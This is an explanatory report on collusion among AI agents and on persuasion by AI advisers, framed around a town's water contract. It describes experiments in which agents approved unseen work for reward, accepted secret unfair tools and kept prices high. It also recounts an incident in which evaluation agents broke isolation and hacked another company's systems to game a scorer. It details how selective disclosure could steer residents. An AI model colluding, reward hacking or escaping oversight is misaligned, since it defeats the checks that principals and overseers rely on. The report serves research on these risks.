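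Partial loyalty makes it easier for the town to break up collusion. In the earlier example, a representative with a λ of 0.5 wants to sign the contract, but one with a λ of 0.2 wants to renegotiate it and would dissent even without a bonus.

### Diverse systems that check one another

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks very capable AI systems would not collude against humans as a matter of course. People who worry about such systems often assume they would, which would make it pointless to use one system to check another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) restates an argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, urged him to publish the idea.

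The argument concerns systems that answer questions, perhaps far better than people can, and that might deceive people to pursue goals of their own. Drexler thinks that whether these systems collude depends on how people arrange them. The table's first two columns give his conditions, and the third applies them to agents with a shared objective.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Effect of the harder condition if all share one objective |
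|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Coordination gets harder, but there are no defectors to fear |
| A scheme that survives some defectors | A scheme that one defector ruins | None, since nobody wants to defect |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Different histories hinder coordination; opposed objectives would end the shared-objective case |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Helps, unless the agents can predict one another |
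| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, mostly out of sight | Removes a threat of punishment that the group did not need |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Ignorance of the situation | Helps, since an agent may not know that the others share its objective |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the second column are practical, and that designers often have other reasons to choose them. Several different systems are likely to propose better plans than one, and separate critics catch more errors. He would have AI systems propose and criticise plans, people choose one, and other systems carry it out and monitor it. The town has done nearly the reverse, with representatives that resemble one another, talk freely and make the choice themselves.

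The cartel condition supports his point about numbers. Suppose firms split a profit of 11 equally, and any one of them could briefly take all of it by undercutting the others before punishment reduced profits to zero. The threshold for d is 0.5 with two firms and 10/11, or about 0.91, with eleven, because each of the eleven gets only 1 from colluding and so is far more tempted to cheat.

But having many representatives helps much less when a scheme can survive defectors. Suppose each of the eleven representatives has a 10 percent chance of defecting, independently of the others. All eleven stay in the scheme only 31 percent of the time, but at least six, enough to win a majority vote, stay in more than 99.9 percent of the time. Similarly, rulers who fear a coup keep their inner circles small because a coup doesn't need everyone, so each additional member is another possible recruit.

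### Objections to relying on diversity

Critics have replied that it is naive to design a game for much smarter players and expect them to play it as intended. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, they will look for a way to cooperate, and people may not foresee the method. For example, each system could predict what the others will do and cooperate if it expects them to cooperate.

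Copies may not need to model each other in detail to collude. Consider a single vote with two representatives and the payoffs from the cartel example. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both expose the scheme. If only one exposes it, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a representative believes there is a probability p that the other will make the same choice. Its expected payoff is then 3p from silence and p + 5(1 − p) from exposure. Silence is better if p is above 5/7 (about 0.71), and two copies of a model could easily make the same choice more often than that. This reasoning is invalid in conventional game theory, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. It is an open question whether language models would follow it.

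A further objection is that agents with different objectives can still share an interest in escaping supervision. For example, two representatives might each want their own water plan adopted, when the residents would reject both plans if they read them carefully. If the agents keep the residents from reading the plans and toss a coin to choose between them, each has an even chance of winning instead of none. Only exactly opposed objectives would remove this incentive. If each agent counts its own victory as +1, its rival's as −1 and the failure of both plans as 0, the coin toss is worth 0 on average to each, the same as letting the residents read the plans. Developers can easily reverse the sign of a reward in training, but they cannot yet be confident that the trained model will pursue exactly that reward.

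The practical objections seem strongest for AI representatives. Many agents work over the internet, where it is hard to limit whom they contact. Nakamura and colleagues discuss the danger that agents could use message boards to collude, and cite a real incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Language models also learn from much of the same text, which gives them a lot of shared knowledge they can use to predict one another. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so a group of representatives can easily consist of copies of the same model.

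None of this refutes Drexler, who claims only that collusion is fragile under conditions that designers could naturally create, however intelligent the systems are. To prove him wrong, critics would have to show that every possible arrangement fails, and they have not done so. His claim gives the town a reason to try such arrangements, but it does not show that the town's current representatives are safe.

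When agents share an objective, they have nothing to bargain over, so the critics' point about clever bargaining becomes irrelevant and even fairly simple agents could collude. Drexler's conditions that depend on defectors also stop working, which leaves his case depending almost entirely on whether the agents' objectives really differ. A copy told to act as a critic may still have the same goal as the others.

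Preventing copies with a shared objective from communicating can still make coordination harder, because they can't tell one another about new facts, such as which clause a particular resident has started asking about. An auditor can also do this by saving a copy of an agent and asking it many versions of a question, since the copy can't know what the others have answered. Neither measure stops the copies from following a plan that each would arrive at by itself.

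### When a group counts as one agent

Eleven representatives with the same objective behave much like a single agent with eleven votes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as a collective agent if one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single agent that rationally pursues a goal. The members need not intend to act together, or even want the same thing.

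Their first example is actor-critic, a common type of learning system. The actor chooses the actions that the critic scores highest, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither is trying to maximize reward, but the whole system acts as if it were. Two representatives could combine in the same way. If one drafts whatever summary the other predicts the residents will approve, the pair pursues approval, although neither does so alone.

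The single-agent description must also stay correct when something changes. Suppose an observer has a detailed model of all eleven representatives and a simple model that treats the group as one agent. If the observer changes the representatives' preferences in the detailed model and makes the corresponding change in the simple one, both should predict the same group decision. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if this holds for every change under consideration.

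Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. Without this condition, even a stone would count as an agent, because it acts rationally if we describe it as equally satisfied with every outcome. They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member sticks to one strategy regardless of the others' strategies and the rest of the situation. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's decision directly depends.

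Collective agency can be a matter of degree. In a simulation, the 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much pollution their own country should allow. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the prediction errors were 95 percent smaller than those of a baseline that ignored the changes. They were 89 percent smaller under median voting and 9 percent larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

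How a group combines its votes therefore affects how closely it behaves like a single agent. The comparison somewhat favours the first rule, because the predictions rely on an assumption that is known to hold for that rule but may not hold for the others. The simulated citizens also always choose their best response, whereas real language models do not always do so.

A group can behave like a single agent without colluding, as a council does when it faithfully pursues its residents' wishes. Whether it is colluding depends on which goal best predicts its behaviour. The town could test this by rewriting the cost clause in plain words and watching the vote. Representatives that had misread the clause should change their votes, while a group whose goal is to get the agreement signed should find another reason to accept.

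The town could also offer one representative a large reward for exposing a contract it already knows is bad. A cartel member may well take the reward, but an agent that shares the group's objective will refuse it. Either test could fail if the representatives recognise it and behave well until it ends. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own audits, and did not directly measure how often their agents realised they were being tested.

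## What experiments show about collusion among language-model agents

Language-model agents have colluded in experiments on pricing, card games and checking one another's work, often without being told to. The agents may collude because they are rewarded for it, in which case they would stop if the reward were removed. They may be imitating their peers, in which case they would behave honestly among honest agents. Or they may be pursuing a goal of their own, which would persist even if the reward or the other agents changed. Each possibility would require a different remedy. Most experiments cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not remove a possible cause, such as the reward or the partner.

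### Two agents that could not check each other's work

The most informative evidence comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, 2026) and two later papers that reuse its set-up. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this set-up as a game of ten episodes for two agents. In each episode, an agent solves its own task, such as looking for a bug in code, then exchanges messages with its partner and accepts or rejects the partner's work. Both agents remember all earlier episodes.

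The rule allows an agent to accept only after it has received the partner's complete work log. But a log runs to thousands of characters, and the message limit lets through only about a thousand per episode, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. The reward favours the opposite. Every verdict that matches the true quality of the work adds 10 points to a score the two agents share. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, the expected rewards are

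accept: 10p

reject: 10(1 − p)

For one of the models, p = 0.87, so accepting unseen work earns 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns 1.3. The agents also learn after each episode whether their verdicts were right, so an agent that follows the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log. According to Luo and colleagues, 93.6 percent of the original study's runs, across ten models, had at least one collusive episode. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion became the norm in 79 percent of runs and occurred in 66 percent of all episodes. Those figures look right, since Luo and colleagues rescored the original records for ten of the fifty task sequences and got ten-model averages of 92, 77 and 63 percent on the same three measures. The table shows five of the ten models.

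| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86% |

All five models solved most of their tasks, so they faced much the same incentive. Their collusion rates still ranged from 14 to 85 percent, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

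Rzeczpospolita describes three routes into collusion. In 90 percent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's runs, the agents openly agreed to accept each other's work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common route was reactive (62.5 percent), in which one agent accepted first and collected the reward, and then the other followed. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly took a silent route (68 percent), in which both agents separately concluded they could ignore the rule.

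It is debatable whether this counts as collusion. The rule as written made it impossible to approve good work, and Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed". But there was some harm. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, about one in ten verdicts approved work that was wrong, and a resident who relied on those checks would have wrongly believed that someone had read the log.

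### Removing the reward, the partner and the memory

Cahyono's experiment comes closest to separating the three explanations. He let pairs of agents play until they had colluded twice, saved their history, and resumed from it several times with one thing changed. He did this with 15 pairs for each of three models, using only the code-checking tasks. The table shows how often both agents then accepted without the log.

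| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward from the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and a newcomer replaces one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never had a reward never colluded, so the reward evidently starts the behaviour. But the agents mostly kept colluding after the reward stopped, which suggests they were not merely responding to it. The rates may overstate how persistent collusion is in general, since Cahyono resumed only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes.

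Imitation explains little of this behavior. Without a reward, newcomers never accepted unseen work, even though their partners kept doing so in 56 to 99 percent of verdicts. When the reward continued, newcomers did learn to accept it. Gemini newcomers did so in 49 percent of verdicts beside an experienced colluder and 22 percent beside another newcomer, so a colluding partner can speed up the learning. Luo and colleagues found that an honest partner also made little difference. Qwen agents accepted work without the log in 72.5 percent of verdicts when the partner was like them and in 69 percent when it had been trained to refuse.

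The agents also don't seem to have had approving work as a goal in itself. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and planted faulty work. Agents that had been colluding rejected it in 133 of 135 cases, whereas an agent with that goal would have accepted it. The memory test also suggests that the agents had no such goal, since a lasting goal in the model itself should have survived the loss of one conversation's history.

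The best explanation is probably that the agents learned from the reward to treat a summary as good enough evidence, and kept doing so after the reward ended because the lesson remained in their memory. Luo and colleagues looked for this lesson in the private notes that agents write after each episode. In the original records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents that were still rejecting, 63.8 percent accepted in the episode after such a note, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes. But deleting the notes from memory barely reduced collusion in Cahyono's experiment, presumably because the agents' chat and their stated reasons for earlier verdicts contained the same lesson.

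Rzeczpospolita reports another result that counts against simple obedience. Collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 percent to zero when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of accurate verdicts. The newspaper interprets this to mean that agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by a higher aim, judging the work correctly. If so, a crude bonus for every signed contract might corrupt a representative less than a seemingly harmless bonus for being right. It would be rash to rely on this result before someone has repeated it with other models.

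### Why a fine for bad approvals may fail

The town might try to fix the incentive by fining a representative whenever it approves something faulty. Luo and colleagues work out how large the fine would have to be. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and approving faulty work costs an additional λ. Blind approval still pays better on average unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

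The more reliable the representatives usually are, the harder it is to make them check, because the fine has to be larger. It has to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward when 87 percent of the work is correct, and 36 times when 95 percent is correct.

Cahyono tested a fine of 10 points for each acceptance without the log. When the agents saw only a lower score, they still colluded in 66 to 100 percent of episodes. A message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19 percent in GPT-6-Luna, but the rate stayed above 80 percent in the other two models.

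Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward that depends on evidence. The agent gains a point for judging the work correctly when it has the full log. It loses a point for accepting work without the log, even if the work is good, and receives no penalty for rejecting work without it. In Qwen3.6-27B, this training reduced collusion from 65 percent of episodes to 1 percent, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same. The trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, but they rarely changed their verdicts in response.

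The method needs an automatic test of whether the evidence arrived. This test was easy to build here because a program could compare the messages with the log. For the water contract, a program could confirm that a representative had received the whole text, but not that it had understood the cost clause.

### Teammates who can talk in private

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents cooperative jobs such as dividing up software tasks, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. In their main test, two of the agents could also talk privately. Under the first set of instructions, these two had the same cooperative task as the other agents and no extra incentive. Under the second, they were to maximise their own combined score.

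The researchers measured regret as the group's loss compared with its usual result. Because this doesn't show who gained, they also calculated each agent's individual regret, which is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average individual regret minus the pair's. If the others could each have gained 5 more points and each partner only 2, the advantage is 3. A language model also rated the pair's messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

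| Effect of the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's score |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from the left-hand column that most models tend to collude unprompted. The count alone is weak evidence for this. If the private channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half the models. It would rise in 11 or more of the 19 about one time in three, but in 15 or more only about one time in a hundred. The group as a whole also lost little under ordinary instructions.

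One of the messages that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion is hard to object to. In it, an agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that its partner take a different one so that they don't duplicate work, as good colleagues would. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an additional chance to talk. Giving the same two agents a second channel that everyone could read would have been a useful comparison.

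The right-hand column is stronger evidence, but of obedience, because the agents were told to favour their partner. Their success depended on their position. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed. In the town, the representative that drafts the contract summary would probably need the closest watching.

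### An openly unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would choose to accept a tool for colluding. In groups of four, the agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which they collected apples and had to keep a shared river clean so that more would grow. The researchers offered an agent either private communication or private strategic advice, to share with a partner of its choice. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could decline without penalty, but it could expect to score more points with the tool.

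Ten of the twelve models accepted the offer at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted private communication every time and private advice about half the time, while Qwen accepted private communication 58 percent of the time and private advice 90 percent. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger open models and the commercially hosted ones accepted only 0 to 16 percent of the time.

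Obedience seems to account for much of this. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the advice fell from 100 to 14 percent. But the model still always accepted private communication, and the eight open models behaved as before. The offer was also presented as coming from the game's designer. Without that attribution, GPT-4.1 accepted private communication only 52 percent of the time, and the small Qwen2.5-7B never accepted it.

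Many of the models may accept whatever someone in charge offers them. The ten that accepted the unfair tools also accepted fair ones, open to every player, at least 95 percent of the time. That tendency doesn't explain the choices of the two models that at first refused. Under neutral wording, they accepted harmless tools at most 37 percent of the time but the secret ones 49 to 100 percent.

Accepting an offer did not always lead to an alliance, because the partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for almost all the advice offers, and Claude declined, so only 3 percent of the offers led to an alliance.

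Zeng and Rudzicz then observed full games with four small models. With private communication in the card game, allies challenged other players' claims in 31 percent of cases on average, down from 98 percent, and their scores roughly tripled. About three quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The agents worked out these pacts themselves, whereas the strategic advice told them to spare their partner.

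The losers in these games were rival players. A representative that used such a tool to get its own resident's street repaired first would cheat the neighbours but still serve that resident. The experiment shows that many models will harm outsiders for an advantage, but not whether they would act against the person they represent.

### Sellers, queues and teams of specialists

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025) simulated 15 ways in which groups of agents can go wrong, using models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one simulation, sellers drifted towards prices above the competitive level, although they had no instruction to cooperate and no explicit way of coordinating. In another, agents competed for cheap computing time, and in four of six trials some of them formed a coalition that kept it from the others.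 Warnings against collusion often failed when the agents could still gain from colluding and nothing enforced the warning.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a similar failure. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms and tended to keep them high even when instructed not to collude. The reward overrode an explicit instruction, so these agents were obedient only in the sense that they pursued a higher score. An agent that keeps prices high is still loyal to the firm it represents, because it makes the firm money, but it harms the customers who pay those prices.

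The same paper considers the objection that such games leave out much of what makes real markets unpredictable, including uncertain demand and new competitors. It responds that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and repeated dealings. Both points seem fair, and they leave the size of the risk in real markets unknown. The paper also describes steering the agents' reasoning towards collusion or competition. Another language model could not detect this steering from the written reasoning. An agent's stated reasons may therefore not reveal what it is pursuing, which matters for the third explanation.

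In one simulation by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, deference produced a similar outcome without any gain to the agents, which is closer to conformity than to collusion. One agent in a medical workflow recommended a treatment based on guidelines, and another, playing a senior clinician, recommended a different one. Later agents, including one assigned to audit the decision, deferred to the senior clinician in all ten runs.

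Teams of agents can also do harm by doing their assigned work well. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on consultancy and software tasks. On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, and human raters also found their proposals less ethical. Single agents refused more tasks, but that explained only part of the gap. In the teams, one agent made a proposal and others with different specialities improved it.

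Each specialist could make the proposal a little more effective without being responsible for its overall effect on people. They did not form a coalition with a secret aim, and the problem could arise without one. Similarly, if each of the town's representatives negotiated one clause of the water contract, they might produce a well-drafted contract with terms that no single representative would have proposed.

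### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case outside a controlled experiment happened in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated and together broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Luo and colleagues report that no person directed the agents, and that an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass unsolvable tasks.

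As in the checking game, the agents could not complete their task properly but could still try to get a score. Among the causes, OpenAI listed reward hacking (getting the score without doing the intended task), unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The list includes both obedience to the reward and imitation, but investigators cannot tell from the records of one incident how much each contributed, because nobody reran it without the score or with isolated agents.

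The incident shows that agents can collude when something real is at stake, not only in toy games. But these agents were also taking a test, and the score seems to have motivated them. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about agents that negotiate for residents and have no score to improve.

### From these experiments to the town's representatives

How much an experiment says about representatives depends on what the researchers varied and on who paid for the collusion.

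| Experiment | Did it remove the reward? | Did it change the peers? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a partner's work (Cahyono) | Yes | Yes | Whoever relied on the checks |
| Private channel (Nakamura and colleagues) | No, but it added a goal for the pair | No | The other agents |
| Unfair tools (Zeng and Rudzicz) | Partly, by dropping the instruction to maximise | No | The other players |
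| Pricing with DeepSeek-R1 | No, but it forbade collusion | No | Customers |
| Teams of specialists | No | It compared teams with single agents | People the proposals affected |

The checking game is the best evidence on collusion against principals because it was the only game that harmed the people the agents were supposed to serve. It also resembles what a town might do, such as asking each representative to approve another's summary of the contract. The representatives would then have a rule that takes effort to follow and a partner that is usually right.

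Agents in these experiments needed several rounds of feedback to learn to collude. In Luo and colleagues' runs, neither agent accepted without the log in the first episode, and Cahyono's newcomers also began by rejecting. Eleven representatives that meet once, vote and lose their memory would have no time to learn to collude this way, though they could still arrive with a shared objective from training. A permanent council that remembers every earlier vote is at much greater risk, and replacing one member at a time would leave the others' habits in place.

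The feedback would also be different. Agents in the checking game quickly learned whether their partner's work was correct, but residents might not discover what a water contract costs them for years. Until then, they could only report how satisfied they were. A representative rewarded for satisfaction might learn that careful objections annoy people, a similar lesson drawn from less reliable feedback. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

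These experiments also hardly examine the relationship between a representative and its principal. Nakamura and colleagues had each agent stand in for a participant in a scheduling task, but they studied how false claims about someone spread, not whether agents would make deals against their own principals. A representative might follow a real resident's wishes more reliably than a rule in a prompt, or it might disregard them too when doing so raises its score.

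None of the experiments found clear evidence that the agents had goals of their own. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers supplied nearly every objective through a score or an instruction. If training had left an agent with a preference for signed contracts, for example, most of these tests would not have revealed it, because they gave the agent no contracts to sign.

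## How advisers with one objective can bring people to the same conclusion

Suppose the residents keep the vote for themselves and use the eleven agents only as advisers. If the agents share the objective of getting the water contract signed, they have to persuade the residents, and they may do so without saying anything false.

### Persuasion without lying

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone can sway a rational person who knows about the attempt. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants a just verdict. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report whatever they show. Persuasion here means influencing behaviour by providing information (Kamenica, 2019), which excludes bribes and threats.

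Their numbers also apply to the town. Suppose 30 percent of such plans are good, and a resident accepts a plan if she thinks it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Without advice, she rejects every plan. If an adviser had each plan examined thoroughly, the resident would accept 30 plans out of 100.

An adviser that wants a plan accepted can improve its chances with a less thorough inspection. It could choose one that passes every good plan and three in seven bad ones, perhaps because the inspector looks only at the newest pipes.

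| Result of the inspection | Good plans | Bad plans | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The resident accepts all 60 plans that pass. She reasons correctly, since she knows why the adviser chose this inspection, and a plan that passes has a 50 percent chance of being good. With a more lenient inspection, a plan that passed would have less than a 50 percent chance of being good and she would reject everything, so the adviser can get at most 60 percent of plans accepted.

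The advice does not make her right more often. If she rejected every plan, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. If she follows the inspection, she correctly accepts 30 good plans and correctly rejects 40 bad ones, so she is still right in 70. All eleven residents hear the same result, so they vote alike. The town unanimously accepts 60 plans, and half of them are bad.

A stricter standard would help the residents. If they accepted only plans that were at least 75 percent likely to be good, the adviser would need an inspection that let through only 10 bad plans, and the residents would be right in 90 cases. But they would have to keep to that standard even when a plan was 60 percent likely to be good and, by their own reckoning, they should accept it.

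The model assumes that the adviser cannot hide or alter a result. An AI adviser might not mention a failed inspection, so the residents should treat silence as bad news. The model also assumes that the residents know how lenient the inspection is. People who used the same adviser for hundreds of contracts could learn this from experience, but a town that signs one water contract in twenty years cannot.

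### More advisers with the same aim

Two independent inspections of this kind would cut the number of accepted plans from 60 to about 43, since only 9 in 49 bad plans would pass both. Eleven would protect the residents from virtually all bad plans.

Advisers that all want acceptance will therefore cite the same inspection rather than run separate ones. However many tests they publish, the combined results amount to one large test, which cannot win more than 60 percent. As long as the residents know that all the advice rests on one inspection, adding advisers with the same aim helps neither the town nor the advisers.

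People often treat sources with a common origin as if they were independent. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, list this "correlation neglect" among the obstacles to good online deliberation. A resident who mistook eleven mentions of one inspection for eleven inspections would be 99.98 percent sure that a plan was good when the chance was only 50 percent.

The advisers could then persuade her with a much weaker inspection, one that nine in ten bad plans pass. A single pass would raise her confidence only from 30 to 32 percent, but what she took to be eleven passes would raise it to 58 percent, enough for her to accept. Experiments would have to test whether people count agreeing agents this way.

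### Which facts each person hears

Separate advisers can also tell their residents different things. Suppose each adviser privately shows its resident one finding, and the contract needs six votes. If a plan is good, every resident sees a favourable finding. If it is bad, then in 11 cases out of 14 the advisers pick six residents at random to see a favourable finding and show the other five an unfavourable one. In the other three cases, every resident sees an unfavourable finding.

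As before, each resident sees a favourable finding for all 30 good plans and for 30 of the 70 bad ones, so she still accepts a plan when its finding is favourable. But those 30 bad plans now differ from resident to resident, and 55 bad plans get the six votes they need.

| What the advisers do | Plans accepted out of 100 | Bad plans among them | Vote on those bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every plan thoroughly | 30 | 0 | |
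| Tell everyone the result of one lenient inspection | 60 | 30 | 11 to 0 |
| Show favourable findings to just enough residents | 85 | 55 | 6 to 5 |
| Cite a very weak inspection eleven times, and residents count it as eleven | 93 | 63 | 11 to 0 |

These are worked examples, not measurements. The result in the third row depends on advisers coordinating, because they have to agree on which six residents to win over, and on residents voting on what they have seen without sharing it with each other. If the town required a unanimous vote, showing favourable findings to six people would no longer be enough, and the ceiling would go back to 60.

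### An adviser with the opposite aim

The result changes if a second adviser wants the contract rejected and can order its own inspections. Of the 60 plans that passed the lenient inspection, 30 are good, and the second adviser only has to prove that one of them is. Of the other 59 plans, 29 are good, or 49 percent, so the residents reject all 59 and accept only the proven plan, whereas before they accepted all 60.

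It would have done better to reveal everything at the start and win 30. The same logic applies whenever the residents are unsure. If they are inclined to accept, the opponent gains by revealing a little more, and if they are inclined to reject, the supporter does. So neither adviser can keep the residents in doubt for long, even though neither cares about informing them.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan reached a related result in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), where the experts already know the truth and can say whatever they like. A decision maker never benefits from consulting a second expert biased in the same direction as the first, but always benefits if the second has the opposite bias. Even with opposite biases, full disclosure may require a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other.

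Rivalry does not always have this effect. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that the effect of rivalry on disclosure depends on what information each side can produce. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) reaches a more favourable result for cases where every sender can run any test, including one that depends on its rivals' results. An opponent in the town that could read only the other advisers' summaries would be much weaker, because it could not find the one fact that changes the vote.

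Rivals may each promote their own proposal, as several water operators might, rather than argue for and against the same plan. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) examines this case and shows that each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit.

Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. In *Competition in Persuasion*, an experiment with the same title as the earlier paper, Wu and Ye found that a lone sender used a noisy test and the receiver followed its recommendation, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. When two competing senders revealed information in turn, they revealed more in total, and the first relied less on the noisy test. AI advisers may not behave the same way, especially if the supposed opponent secretly shares the others' objective.

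### Information cascades

Residents can also reach a unanimous mistake by learning from one another, which economists call an information cascade. Unlike in ordinary conformity, each person who follows the others has a good reason to do so.

Suppose the residents initially think the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and each resident's own reading of it is right 70 percent of the time. They vote openly, one after another. If the first two vote to accept, the third has evidence of two favourable readings. Even if her own reading is unfavourable, the plan is still 70 percent likely to be good, so she accepts. The others therefore can't infer her reading from her vote, which leaves the fourth resident and everyone after in the same position as the third.

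If the first two residents disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two start over. With eleven residents, this procedure gives the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if they all voted in secret. The group is unanimous more than half the time, although a unanimous vote is based on only two readings.

A cascade is fragile for the same reason. If an engineer publicly reported a problem with the plan, and her reading were as reliable as two residents' readings combined, her report could offset the first two votes and lead people to think for themselves again. Residents could also prevent the cascade by telling one another what they had read in the contract, not only how they voted.

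### What each person learns about the others

Both remedies depend on the residents having direct contact with one another. If a resident hears about her neighbours only through an adviser, the adviser chooses which of their views she hears.

Suppose five residents lean towards accepting the plan and six towards rejecting it. Taken together, their readings imply only a 30 percent chance that it is good. Each of the six asks her adviser what other people think, and the adviser truthfully replies that two neighbours who read the plan separately both support it. If all six take those two neighbours as typical, they each conclude that the plan is 70 percent likely to be good and change their minds. The residents then accept it by eleven votes to none.

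A more suspicious resident would ask how the adviser picked those neighbours. Even if the plan is bad, the adviser could find two supporters among the other ten residents about 85 percent of the time. The message is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and she should still think the plan has about a one in three chance of being good.

In an ordinary cascade, a bad plan wins unanimous acceptance only if the first two residents both misread it, which happens 9 percent of the time. Advisers who report selectively need just two supporters anywhere in the group, so they could get the same result 89 percent of the time if residents took their reports at face value. A resident who asked a neighbour's adviser for a second opinion would hear the names of the same two supporters.

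Whether people hear reasons or see only numbers also matters. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had 44 students draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, using a tool that predicted how much support each draft would get from 90 people who had been interviewed. Some students saw only the predicted support, while others could also listen to the interviewees explain their views. The second group's drafts acknowledged more perspectives. Students in that group also reported understanding other people's views better, although self-reports from a small study are weak evidence of this.

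The tool shows how much an adviser decides when it passes on somebody's reasons. A language model first predicts whether an interviewee would support a draft, then picks clips from the interview that back up the prediction. On the two original policies, about 82 percent of its predictions matched what people had said. When a prediction is wrong, the tool could assemble a person's real words into a case for a view they do not hold.

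### Who drafts the common text

The best evidence on drafting comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

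The system uses two language models. One reads the participants' opinions and writes many candidate statements. The other predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Criticism and revision follow, as in the procedure Jarrett and colleagues studied.

In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and earned a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

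The effect on people's own views matters more for the town. After deliberation, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in one set of groups, and the other sets showed similar increases. In a separate test, participants rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and those groups did not move closer together. A shared statement therefore seems to bring people closer in a way that reading one another's opinions does not. It may not matter much that an AI wrote the statement, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

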